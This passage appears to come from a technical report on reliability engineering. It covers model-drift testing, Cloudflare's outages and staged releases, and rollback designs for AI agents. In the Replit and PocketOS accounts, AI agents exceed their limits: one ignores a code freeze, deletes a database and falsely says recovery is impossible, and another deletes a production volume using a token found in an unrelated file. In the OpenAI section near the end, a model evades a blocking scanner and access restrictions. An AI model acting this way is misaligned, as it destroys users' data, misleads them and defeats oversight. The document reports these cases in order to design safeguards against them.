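Labelling each complaint with the server that produced the answer would have made the early signal much stronger. Short requests on the long-input servers would have shown a complaint rate of 50% from the first day. Recording the server requires no access to what the user wrote. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes, and labels for the server, software version and settings would have provided one. These labels would have been less useful for the deletion bug unless they had also included how long each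 session had been idle.

### One measure for everything, or one for each part

An automated test of the whole system could replace some of this reliance on users, since no one has to guess where the fault is. But the results would be noisy, since even an unchanged model may get a question right one day and wrong the next. This happens because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server processes at the same time.

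Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reduce the noise by comparing answers question by question. Only questions on which the old and new versions differ carry information. If $b$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right, the test asks whether

$$\hat q = \frac{b}{b+c}$$

is further above one half than chance would explain. In one experiment, compressing some of a model's calculations lowered its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent would have hidden this drop in the noise, but the paired test detected it clearly. Questions that both versions always answer correctly add cost and no information, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing them.

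From their formula for the test's sensitivity, the number of questions needed is roughly

$$N \approx p\left(\frac{2.49}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the drop in accuracy and $p$ is the share of questions on which the versions differ. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a drop of 3 percentage points and $p = 0.10$, it takes about 690 questions.

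Suppose misrouting lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the requests it affected. Anthropic gives no such figure, but the example shows how much the location of a test matters. $p$ would be 0.10 for tests through the normal route and 0.30 for tests on the faulty servers alone.

| Where the test questions go | Drop in average accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal route, 0.8% misrouted | 0.16 points | About 240,000 |
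| Normal route, 16% misrouted | 3.2 points | About 600 |
| Long-input servers only | 20 points | About 50 |

Testing each group of servers separately finds the fault with far fewer questions and shows where it is, but it also produces more false alarms. With ten groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 40% of test rounds. Lowering the rate to 0.5% means each group needs about 90 questions, or 900 in total, still far fewer than 240,000. A broad test is better for faults that affect a large share of requests or arise in a part nobody has thought to test separately.

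Outsiders can usually test only the normal route. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. A change must reach about 13.8 percentage points to stand out in one day's results, 4.8 in a week's and 2.3 in a month's. The length limits, which lowered one of Anthropic's scores by 3%, were active for only four days, so such a tracker would probably have missed them.

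A much cheaper test checks for any change in the model's behavior instead of a loss of accuracy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its reply. If the averages shift by more than chance would explain, something has changed. The method could detect a single step of additional training, and an hourly test would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions. The researchers used it to monitor 189 public endpoints for more than four months.

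The alarm doesn't show what changed or whether the answers became worse, so a planned improvement can also set it off. In early August, ten requests through the normal route would have had only about an 8% chance of reaching any of the wrong servers. An operator could avoid this by sending the letter to every group of servers. Even then, the test might miss a fault in token selection, because it checks the probabilities rather than the token the software chooses.

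None of these tests would have triggered the deletion bug in Claude Code, which appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Benchmark tasks normally run without such a break. To find the bug, a tester would have had to start a task in the public version, leave it for more than an hour, resume it and check whether the model still had access to its earlier reasoning. Even that might have missed the bug, because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

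## Cloudflare's outage of November 2025: staged release for code but not for data

Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation in 2025 because its faults produced no error messages. In Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, monitors detected the failure within minutes, but engineers then needed about two hours to find the cause. Cloudflare's servers, located in hundreds of cities, pass traffic between websites and their visitors and block attacks. The outage began with a bad data file for one of its machine-learning models. Cloudflare released new software in stages and checked each stage, but it sent new versions of this file to its whole network at once.

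### How a permission change stopped traffic

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a program. A feature file lists the traits that the model considers. In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure through four steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see details of some underlying tables.
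2. Every five minutes, a program asked this database for a list of columns and built the feature file from the answer. The request didn't specify which set of tables it meant, so the answer now included duplicates.
3. The file grew to more than 200 features, and Cloudflare's distribution system quickly sent it to every server.
4. The traffic software had reserved memory for at most 200 features. It had no way to handle a longer file, so it crashed and visitors got an error page.

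The limit was a precaution against using too much memory, and it looked generous because the model used only about 60 features. Cloudflare says the file doubled, but 120 features would still have fit, so the number of features must have more than tripled.

Engineers were applying the permission change to one part of the database cluster at a time. This did not contain the damage, because a single query to an updated part produced a bad file for the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the fault intermittent. When half the cluster had the change, each new file had an even chance of being good, so the network could recover for five minutes and then fail again.

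### Three hours to restore an old file

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since first errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic begins to fail | 0 |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem | 3 |
| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the damage to two dependent services | 97 |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger | 129 |
| 14:24 | They stop new files and successfully test an old one | 176 |
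| 14:30 | The old file is in place and most traffic flows again | 182 |
| 17:06 | All services work normally | 338 |

Elsewhere in the postmortem, Cloudflare gives the start time as 11:20. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on ThousandEyes' own monitoring, supports the later time, with failures from about 11:30.

Engineers had several reasons to suspect an attack. The repeated recoveries were very unusual for an internal error, and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of huge traffic floods. Its status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. The first visible symptom appeared in Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the traffic software, so engineers spent time limiting accounts and redirecting traffic there.

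Cloudflare's monitoring made the outage slightly worse. Its debugging tools add information to every unexpected error, and there were so many errors that this work slowed the network's responses. Recovery also created new load. After Cloudflare restored the old file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30.

Diagnosis took 129 of the 182 minutes before most traffic recovered. A system that automatically withdraws a change when errors rise can skip most of that time, because it only has to check which machines received the change and whether they are performing worse.

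### How a staged release works

Cloudflare already had such a system for software, called health-mediated deployment. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published after the outage, describes the procedure:

1. The team responsible for a service chooses its health measures, the stages of the release and what should happen if a stage fails.
2. The new version first handles employees' traffic, then that of some free customers, then a growing share of all customers.
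3. At each stage, the system checks the health measures before going further.
4. If they are good, the release advances. If they are not, the system restores the previous version without waiting for a person.

In *Scaling with safety*, Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues give the example of a health measure with a 0.1% limit on the share of requests that returned an internal error over the past ten minutes. If a change breaks every request, the share passes the limit after 0.6 seconds, ignoring the time needed to collect the data. If the change breaks 1% of requests, this takes a minute, and at 0.2% it takes five minutes. If it breaks fewer than 0.1%, the share never passes the limit.

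The system has to measure the error rate separately for machines with the new version. Suppose a change reaches 1% of machines and breaks 5% of their requests. The error rate for the whole network rises by 0.05 percentage points, which is within the 0.1% limit, while the rate on the changed machines is fifty times the limit.

Cloudflare also tests these measures on records of past incidents to find out how long the system would have taken to react. An AI developer could do the same with old logs to estimate detection delay before the next failure occurs.

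### Exposure

The damage from a bad release depends on how many machines receive it and for how long. If stage $k$ covers a share $s_k$ of machines and lasts $t_k$ minutes, the exposure is

$$E = \sum_k s_k \, t_k ,$$

where the sum runs over the stages up to the one that catches the fault. The last $t_k$ includes the time needed to reverse the change. One unit is a minute of exposure on every machine, or a network-minute.

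On a network of 10,000 machines, a faulty change that runs on 1% of them for ten minutes before it is detected causes 1,000 machine-minutes of exposure. If it runs on all of them for a hundred minutes, the exposure is a million machine-minutes, a thousand times as much. The smaller stage accounts for a factor of 100 and the faster detection for a factor of 10.

In a release with four stages of ten minutes each, the exposure depends heavily on which stage catches the fault:

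| Share of machines | Total exposure if this stage catches the fault |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 network-minutes |
| 5% | 0.6 |
| 25% | 3.1 |
| 100% | 13.1 |

If each stage independently catches 80% of the faults that reach it, the average exposure is about 0.4 network-minutes, excluding the 0.16% of faults that all four stages miss. The November outage lasted 182 minutes, though its exposure was somewhat less than 182 network-minutes because the fault was intermittent at first.

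The assumption of independence is optimistic, since the stages normally use the same health measures. A fault that those measures can't detect will pass every stage and affect more and more traffic until somebody complains. Small stages also need enough traffic to reveal a fault. If a fault spoils one request in fifty, a stage needs about 150 requests for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Cloudflare receives that many in a moment, but a small company might need hours.

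### The faster path for configuration

Cloudflare did not apply these controls to configuration, the settings and data files that determine how its software behaves. A separate system delivered configuration to most servers within seconds. This helped Cloudflare respond to attacks, but a configuration error can stop traffic as completely as a bug in the code.

The same gap caused another outage on 5 December 2025. Engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare's postmortem (2025), they used a staged release to increase the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool, which had no effect on customers' traffic, couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched it off using the fast configuration system.

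Switching it off triggered a years-old bug in the old version of the traffic software. Engineers had often used the same kill switch to turn off faulty rules, but never one of this type. Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes, an exposure of 7 network-minutes. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change. If the change had reached only 1% of servers at first, and the system had reversed it within a minute of those alerts, the exposure would have been about 0.01 network-minutes.

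Engineers released the change that looked risky in stages but used a faster path for the one that looked harmless, so their targeted coverage relied on a wrong estimate of risk. Staging every change takes longer, but it doesn't require anyone to guess which changes are dangerous.

### What to do with a bad input

A staged release limits how many machines receive a bad file, but developers also have to decide what a machine does when it gets one. There are three main options:

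- Failing stale means continuing with the last good version.
- Failing open means letting requests through without the check.
- Failing closed means blocking requests until the check works again.

In November, the newer traffic software in effect failed closed, though nobody had chosen this. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors. A system meant to fail open needs a default value that lets people through.

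Cloudflare now prefers to fail stale, and decides case by case whether to fail open or closed when no good version is available. Failing stale would have worked well in November, because a slightly old feature file only makes detection of the newest bots somewhat less accurate. But a server can run on old data for weeks without producing an error, so it also needs an alarm on the file's age.

The choice between open and closed depends on the expected loss from each. Suppose the online shop has a gate that checks refunds, and the gate stops working. A fraudulent refund costs the shop 80 dollars, while delaying an honest one costs 50 cents in staff time. If a share $\pi$ of requests is fraudulent, failing open costs less when

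$$80\,\pi < 0.50\,(1-\pi),$$

that is, when $\pi$ is below about 0.6%. This assumes that the gate fails for unrelated reasons. If a fraudster can crash it with an oversized message, the share of fraud will rise as soon as it fails, and the shop should fail closed.

Failing closed has its own security risk, because customers may look for a way around the protection. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies to ask after the November outage, including what emergency routing changes they made and whether they have a plan to undo them.

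### Cloudflare's repair programme

In December 2025, Cloudflare prioritized the repair work over everything else and aimed to finish by the end of March 2026. One of the changes caused another outage on 20 February. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new program meant to replace the risky manual removal of internet address blocks that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Because of a bug in its request, the program received a list of every address block that customers had brought to Cloudflare, not just those due for removal, and began deleting them all.

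The program withdrew blocks gradually, so engineers could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306. At that rate it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. No automatic check stopped it sooner. A rule that halted the program after 1% of blocks would have stopped it in about two minutes. Cloudflare said it would add this kind of safeguard for changes that are too fast or too broad.

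Stopping the program did not restore the addresses. Customers could re-announce many of the blocks themselves, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings on Cloudflare's servers. Engineers finished restoring those at 23:03, more than four hours after they had stopped the deletions. Cloudflare was building a system of saved states that could have reversed such a change almost instantly, but it was not yet in use.

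Cloudflare's *Code Orange* announcement of 1 May 2026 lists what the company had completed:

| Weakness | Completed change |
|---|---|
| Configuration reached every server at once | A tool called Snapstone releases it in stages, with health checks and automatic reversal |
| Bad inputs stopped traffic | Teams reviewed how critical products fail and introduced the stale, open and closed rules |
| Security systems locked staff out of repair tools | 18 key services have backup access, which more than 200 staff practiced using in April |
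| Code assumed that inputs were valid | AI reviewers compare new code with written rules and request a further human review of possible violations |

Backup access matters for any rollback plan. During the 2025 outages, some of the tools engineers needed depended on the systems that had failed. Developers should therefore check that they can restore an AI system when that system isn't working.

Cloudflare says in its announcement that the completed work would have prevented both 2025 outages. This is plausible because the changes directly address the known causes, but it is the company's own judgment. Cloudflare also says that configuration changes go out in stages "in most cases", so some exceptions remain. It was still extending another measure, running separate copies of a service for different groups of customers.

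### The security cost of waiting

The strongest reason for the fast path was that attackers change their methods quickly. A feature file that arrives half an hour late leaves customers less protected against new bots, and a delayed firewall rule can leave a known vulnerability open. The pressure to release quickly has probably increased since then. João (2026) reports in *The Internet Brief #2* that Google's threat researchers found an AI framework that turns security patches into working attacks without human help. He also attributes some outages in November 2026 to companies that patched in a hurry.

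Cloudflare says that changing the whole network almost instantly is often useful but "rarely necessary". Each team can set its own waiting times and error limits, so an urgent service can move through the stages faster than others.

The acceptable delay depends on how often bad files occur. In the four-stage example, the average machine receives a new file about 27 minutes late. Suppose this prevents one outage like November's every year. Machines would work with older data for all 525,600 minutes of the year, so the delay is worthwhile only if this does less than about 0.035% as much harm per minute as a complete outage. Most software easily meets that condition, but threat data may not.

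Much shorter stages would avoid most of this conflict. Sending each file to 1% of machines for one minute would delay it by about a minute for the rest, and a file that crashed servers would expose about 0.01 network-minutes (1% of the network for one minute) before the reversal began. Checking the number of features before sending the file would take almost no time and would have caught the November fault without exposing any customers.

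Neither measure would reliably catch a file of normal size that made the model mistake people for bots. The servers would return no internal errors, so the health measures would also have to compare the share of requests scored as bots between machines with the old file and those with the new one. A real wave of bots would raise that share in both groups, while a bad file would raise it only where it had been installed.

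## Deleted databases: restore points for agents that change records

Cloudflare could easily go back to an old feature file because a program rebuilt the file every five minutes. A customer database is harder to restore because it may hold the only record of bookings and payments, and people keep changing it while engineers look for the fault. AI coding agents deleted two such databases, in July 2025 and April 2026. Both owners got their data back, but each at first had reason to think much of it was gone.

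### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. On 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted the app's database. The database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*.

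The agent could do this because the app used one database for both development and live use, which Lemkin had not realized. He had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only text in the model's input.

Replit's restore points were checkpoints that saved code and data together, using database copies from the company Neon. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. But on 19 July he wrote that the rollback had worked, as The Register reported in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual, while a Replit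 spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* credits the checkpoints.

The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* is sceptical, noting that "production" overstates what was a quickly built test project and that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature. Both points are fair, but a user in a crisis may well ask the agent before checking the documentation. Replit now has the agent search the documentation before it answers. The company also separated the development and production databases, and for most apps the agent can read live data only through a read-only copy, according to Replit's *Development and production*.

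### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and Railway asked for no confirmation, as PocketOS founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

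Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the account. He says customers could not limit Railway's tokens to particular operations or environments. Railway's Abdelwahab answers in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could restrict a token to one workspace or project, but he concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. None of the three kinds of token he describes would have limited the agent to managing domains.

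Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted the volume immediately. It also deleted the volume's backups, or at least made them look unavailable in the dashboard. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disasters. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Both men said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's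 entire database gets their data* reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's access | The app's only database | Everything in the hosting account |
| Missing gate | An enforceable code freeze | A confirmation or delay for deletions through the API |
| Restore points | Checkpoints of code and data | Backups tied to the volume, plus off-site copies |
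| Why recovery looked impossible | The agent said so | The dashboard showed no recent backup |
| Recovery | Rollback | A three-month-old backup, then full recovery by Railway |

Both agents had been given written instructions that should have prevented the deletion. Crane published a message in which his agent listed the rules it had broken, but a model can invent such an explanation afterwards, so the record of its commands is better evidence. In both cases a restore point existed that the owner didn't know about or couldn't see. A practice restore would have shown Lemkin that his restore point worked and Crane that his newest visible backup was out of date.

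### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

How much checking an action needs depends largely on what anyone can do about it afterwards:

| Class | Example | What recovery achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing an address while the old one is on file | The record is exactly as it was |
| Compensable | Charging a customer's card | A refund returns the money, days later |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer's medical details to a stranger | An apology, but the stranger has read them |

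*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that operators classify actions this way when they write an agent's policies, with an extra class for partly compensable actions. The agent would then need explicit authorization for any action that can't be compensated.

The class of an action can depend on the route the agent takes. Deleting a Railway volume was reversible for 48 hours from the dashboard, but not through the API. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those of backups, which moved API deletions into a safer class without any change to the agents.

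The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels omit which action would reverse the effect, who may take it, what it costs and how long it remains possible. A useful label for Railway's deletion tool would state that the account's owner can restore the volume within 48 hours. The labels are also only as trustworthy as the developer who supplied them.

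### Confirmation and delay

Crane argues that an agent must not be able to confirm its own destructive actions. Having to type the volume's name would make a careless person stop, but an agent can type it too. A confirmation request sent to the owner's phone is safer, as long as the agent can't read the phone's messages.

The person approving an action must also be able to see what could be lost. The prompt "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" doesn't show whether the volume is production or staging, and the agent itself seems to have mistaken a production volume for a staging one. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so the person can inspect them before approving, and would have good reason to refuse if there were none.

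People who get too many approval requests approve them without reading. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and three are irreversible, asking staff to approve only those three gives them a realistic chance of judging each one. Staff can rely on restore points and compensating actions to reverse the other 197.

A delay is useful because it does not depend on anyone's judgment at the moment of the request, but it only works if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company that is closed at weekends might not have found the database missing until Monday.

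### Sagas: booking a trip in which the third step fails

Databases usually protect related changes with a transaction, which makes either all of them or none. This works poorly for a task that takes hours or involves several companies, because a hotel won't lock its rooms while an agent talks to an airline. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long task into separate transactions $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$ and pairs each with a compensating transaction $C_i$. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

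Suppose an agent books a trip:

| Step | Action | Result | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight for $300 | Succeeds | Cancel it; the airline keeps $30 |
| 2 | Book a hotel for $200 | Succeeds | Cancel it for a full refund |
| 3 | Rent a car for $100 | Fails, as no cars are left | None |

The sequence is $T_1, T_2, C_2, C_1$. The failed step needs no compensation because it had no effect, as *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) explains for a system of this kind. The customer has no trip and has lost $30. A saga therefore gives a weaker guarantee than a transaction, which would have left everything unchanged after the failure.

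Steps that are expensive or impossible to undo should generally come last. For example, if the hotel booking fails 5% of the time and the car rental 10%, an agent that books the flight first has to cancel it in $1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 = 14.5\%$ of cases, at an average cost of $4.35 per trip. Booking the flight last avoids this fee, because the agent books it only after the other two steps have succeeded.

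*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that compensation can also fail. If each cancellation works 95% of the time, both work in about 90% of cases, so about one failed trip in ten leaves a booking that a person has to sort out. A saga also leaves its intermediate steps visible to others. While the agent holds the hotel's last room, the hotel may turn another guest away, and cancelling the room later doesn't bring that guest back.

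### When nobody knows whether a step happened

Now suppose the request to the car company times out. The company may have reserved a car even though its reply never arrived. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that an error message alone does not prove that a remote action failed. If the agent treats the step as failed, it may cancel the flight and hotel and leave the customer paying for a car. If it tries again, the customer may end up with two cars.

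The usual protection is to give each request a unique number. When the agent repeats a request with the same number, the car company recognizes it and returns the original result. This works only if the car company stores the numbers, and the agent's developer can't add that feature from outside. If the company doesn't store them, the agent should look up the customer's bookings before it retries or compensates, and ask a person if the answer is unclear.

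Restoring a saved state can cause the same duplication. Suppose the shop's assistant issues a refund and then crashes, and the system restores it to a checkpoint from before the refund. The assistant then has no record of the payment and may pay again. A manager's approval for one refund may also become valid again, because the restored state shows it as unused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a 2026 prototype, ACRFence, that handles such cases by logging irreversible effects and checking the log after every restore. The log and the approvals have to be stored where a rollback can't change them.

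### Recovery systems for agents

*SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to groups of language-model agents, pairing each operation with a compensating one. According to *POLAR*, it generates the compensations when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. Recovery therefore depends on the model writing the compensations correctly. If the hotel also arranged an airport taxi and the model's compensation cancels only the room, the saga finishes without an error but leaves the taxi booked.

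*Planarian* (2026) combines compensation with restore points. It takes snapshots of the agent's local files and programs, and sends calls to remote tools through an intermediary. The intermediary rewrites each supported call into a recoverable form, works out an action that would undo it, and logs that action once the call succeeds. To roll back, the system restores the snapshot and applies the logged actions in reverse order. It handles remote calls one at a time so that their order is always clear.

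*Atomix* (2026) is designed to avoid some compensation by holding effects back. The agent can call tools as it works, but the system makes their effects permanent only when it determines that this is safe. This helps when two agents share a booking. If the booking is locked only during each call, one agent can read it, spend a minute planning and then overwrite a change the other made in the meantime.

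Other systems focus on the agent's own state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its environment and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback by giving a reason, and it returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The lesson should make the same mistake less likely, but if the mistake came from an attacker's hidden instructions, a carelessly written lesson could carry those instructions into the restored state.

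A rollback can fail to restore the agent's state completely. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests on seven families of open-weight models. After a rollback, the server still held cached calculations from the abandoned attempt, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. These calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all of them. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions that keep their cache across a rollback.

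There is much less evidence on whether these systems recover from real accidents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of that information, with far more of the work covering storage and retrieval. They propose an evaluation that scores recovery as well as answer quality, but have run only a pilot so far. None of the 2026 recovery systems compared in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services.

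### How often to save

Frequent restore points take time to create, while infrequent ones mean that more work is lost after a failure. The Young–Daly rule, which comes from supercomputing, balances the two. Let $C$ be the time a save takes, $M$ the mean time between failures and $\tau$ the time between saves. Saving takes up a share $C/\tau$ of the running time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which adds $\tau/(2M)$. The total overhead is

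$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M},$$

and it is lowest when

$$\tau = \sqrt{2CM}.$$

If a save takes 10 seconds and failures are 2,000 seconds apart on average, the best interval between saves is $\sqrt{2 \times 10 \times 2000} = 200$ seconds.

| Time between saves | Time spent saving | Work lost to failures | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 20% | 1.25% | 21.25% |
| 100 seconds | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
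| 200 seconds | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 400 seconds | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

The rule still works with rough estimates. A developer who underestimates the failure rate by a factor of four will save every 400 seconds instead of every 200, which raises the overhead only from 10% to 12.5%.

Making each save faster helps more. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* recommends saving only what has changed since the last restore point. If this cuts the save time from 10 seconds to 0.4, the best interval between saves falls to 40 seconds and the overhead to 2%. However, a restore may then have to combine a full save with a chain of later changes, so systems such as Planarian make a new full save at regular intervals.

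### How long to keep the saves

Designers must choose how many saves to keep as well as how often to save, because the newest save may already contain the error. If errors go unnoticed for up to an hour, a system that saves every 200 seconds must keep saves going back at least $3600/200 = 18$ intervals, which means 19 saved states, counting both ends. With saves every 40 seconds, the same hour covers 90 intervals.

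For live databases, how far back you can restore often matters more than how closely spaced the restore points are. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a service that can restore a production database to a chosen moment, up to 7 days back on one plan and 28 days on the more expensive ones. If an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for ten days, only customers on the more expensive plans can restore the database to a time before the corruption.

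The rule also works only if the saves survive the failure. An agent with full access to an account can delete the backups along with the data, so at least one copy should be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

### Where the rule fails for agents

The Young–Daly rule assumes that a failure is obvious at once, as when a computer crashes. But an agent can make a mistake and carry on for an hour. If mistakes occur at random every 2,000 seconds on average, only about 17% of hours are free of them, so going back an hour after each one would leave the agent with almost no finished work. More frequent saves would not help much. The agent needs a check before each save, so that it stores only states that pass.

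With such a check, a mistake comes to light only at the end of the interval, and the agent loses the whole interval instead of half. If the check takes time $V$ and catches every error, the best spacing is roughly

$$\tau = \sqrt{(C+V)M}.$$

A 10-second save with a 30-second check gives an interval of about 283 seconds. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives its own rule of this type for language models and tests it on GPT-6 Astra. The rule predicted the best interval at every level of checking overhead tested. This result is encouraging, but a program could check each segment of those tasks for correctness, and few business records come with such a program.

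The rule also assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment. An agent is much more dangerous while it is changing a database than while it is reading a manual, so it makes sense to save a restore point just before a risky action, even if none is scheduled. Replit's agent creates checkpoints at milestones and before it tries to fix a critical problem, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

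A computer that restarts after a random hardware fault will probably complete the same calculation on the second try, but an agent that returns to the same state with the same instructions may repeat its mistake. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which agents retried blindly and made the same mistakes again.

### Restoring old data without erasing new work

The strongest objection to rollback is that it also removes all legitimate changes made since the restore point, which can create new faults. After Crane restored PocketOS's three-month-old backup, customers who had joined since the backup was made were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks. Any bookings made after the restore would also have needed merging with the data Railway later recovered.

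The objection is weakest right after a complete deletion, when there is nothing left to overwrite. It is stronger when an agent has damaged a few records without anyone noticing and people are still using the database. Suppose the shop's agent corrupts 40 customer records at 10:00, the shop takes 600 orders, and someone notices the damage at 15:00. Restoring the whole database to just before 10:00 repairs the records but erases the orders. If staff need five minutes to re-enter an order and ten minutes to repair a record, re-entering the orders after a full restore takes 50 hours, while repairing only the damaged records takes less than seven. With 5,000 damaged records, the repairs would take more than 800 hours, and the full restore would be the better choice.

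Staff can speed up the repair by restoring the old data to a separate copy and taking only the damaged records from it. A log of the agent's changes makes this safer. In IT Brew's article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that scripts carry out critical changes and write an "undo file" with the original values. For each of the 40 records, a program can compare the current value with the one the agent wrote and restore the original if they match. If they differ, someone has changed the record since, and a person should decide which value is right.

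Orders that depended on a damaged record are harder to find. If the agent had changed prices instead of addresses, restoring the prices would not correct the orders customers had placed at the wrong prices. The shop would need to know which price each order had used, so the log has to include what later steps read as well as what the agent wrote.

Keeping the state from before a rollback is another inexpensive safeguard. Replit lets users return to a later checkpoint if they have gone back too far, though once they make new changes, the later checkpoints become a separate branch. It also restores code and production data separately, so a developer can withdraw faulty code without erasing customers' orders. The older code may not work with the newer data, so someone has to test the combination before customers use it.

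## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and the move to broader monitoring

Each of the two database deletions involved a single agent working for a customer. In July 2026, about 700 agents in an internal OpenAI test took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using its monitors of agents' reasoning on other work, which it expected to be riskier. It has since extended those monitors to nearly all of its agents.

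### Early failures of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes earlier problems with a model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model found a better way to train a small language model. Its user had told it to post the result only on Slack, but the model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which said to publish results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, whereas earlier models had given up.

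In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other people's private solutions. The model then reworked the attempt so that the scanner no longer recognized it, and its reasoning explicitly described doing so. A gate that checks each action separately can allow a sequence of actions that nobody would approve as a whole.

OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user has examined it. In a replay of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. One of the missed failures was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

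### What OpenAI monitored

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. This is called chain-of-thought monitoring. In August, OpenAI said it had concentrated such monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the coverage before the incident:

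| Work | Monitoring of written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Coding agents used by staff | A "significant majority" of use |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) of the most capable models | Many runs |
| The security tests in the incident | None |

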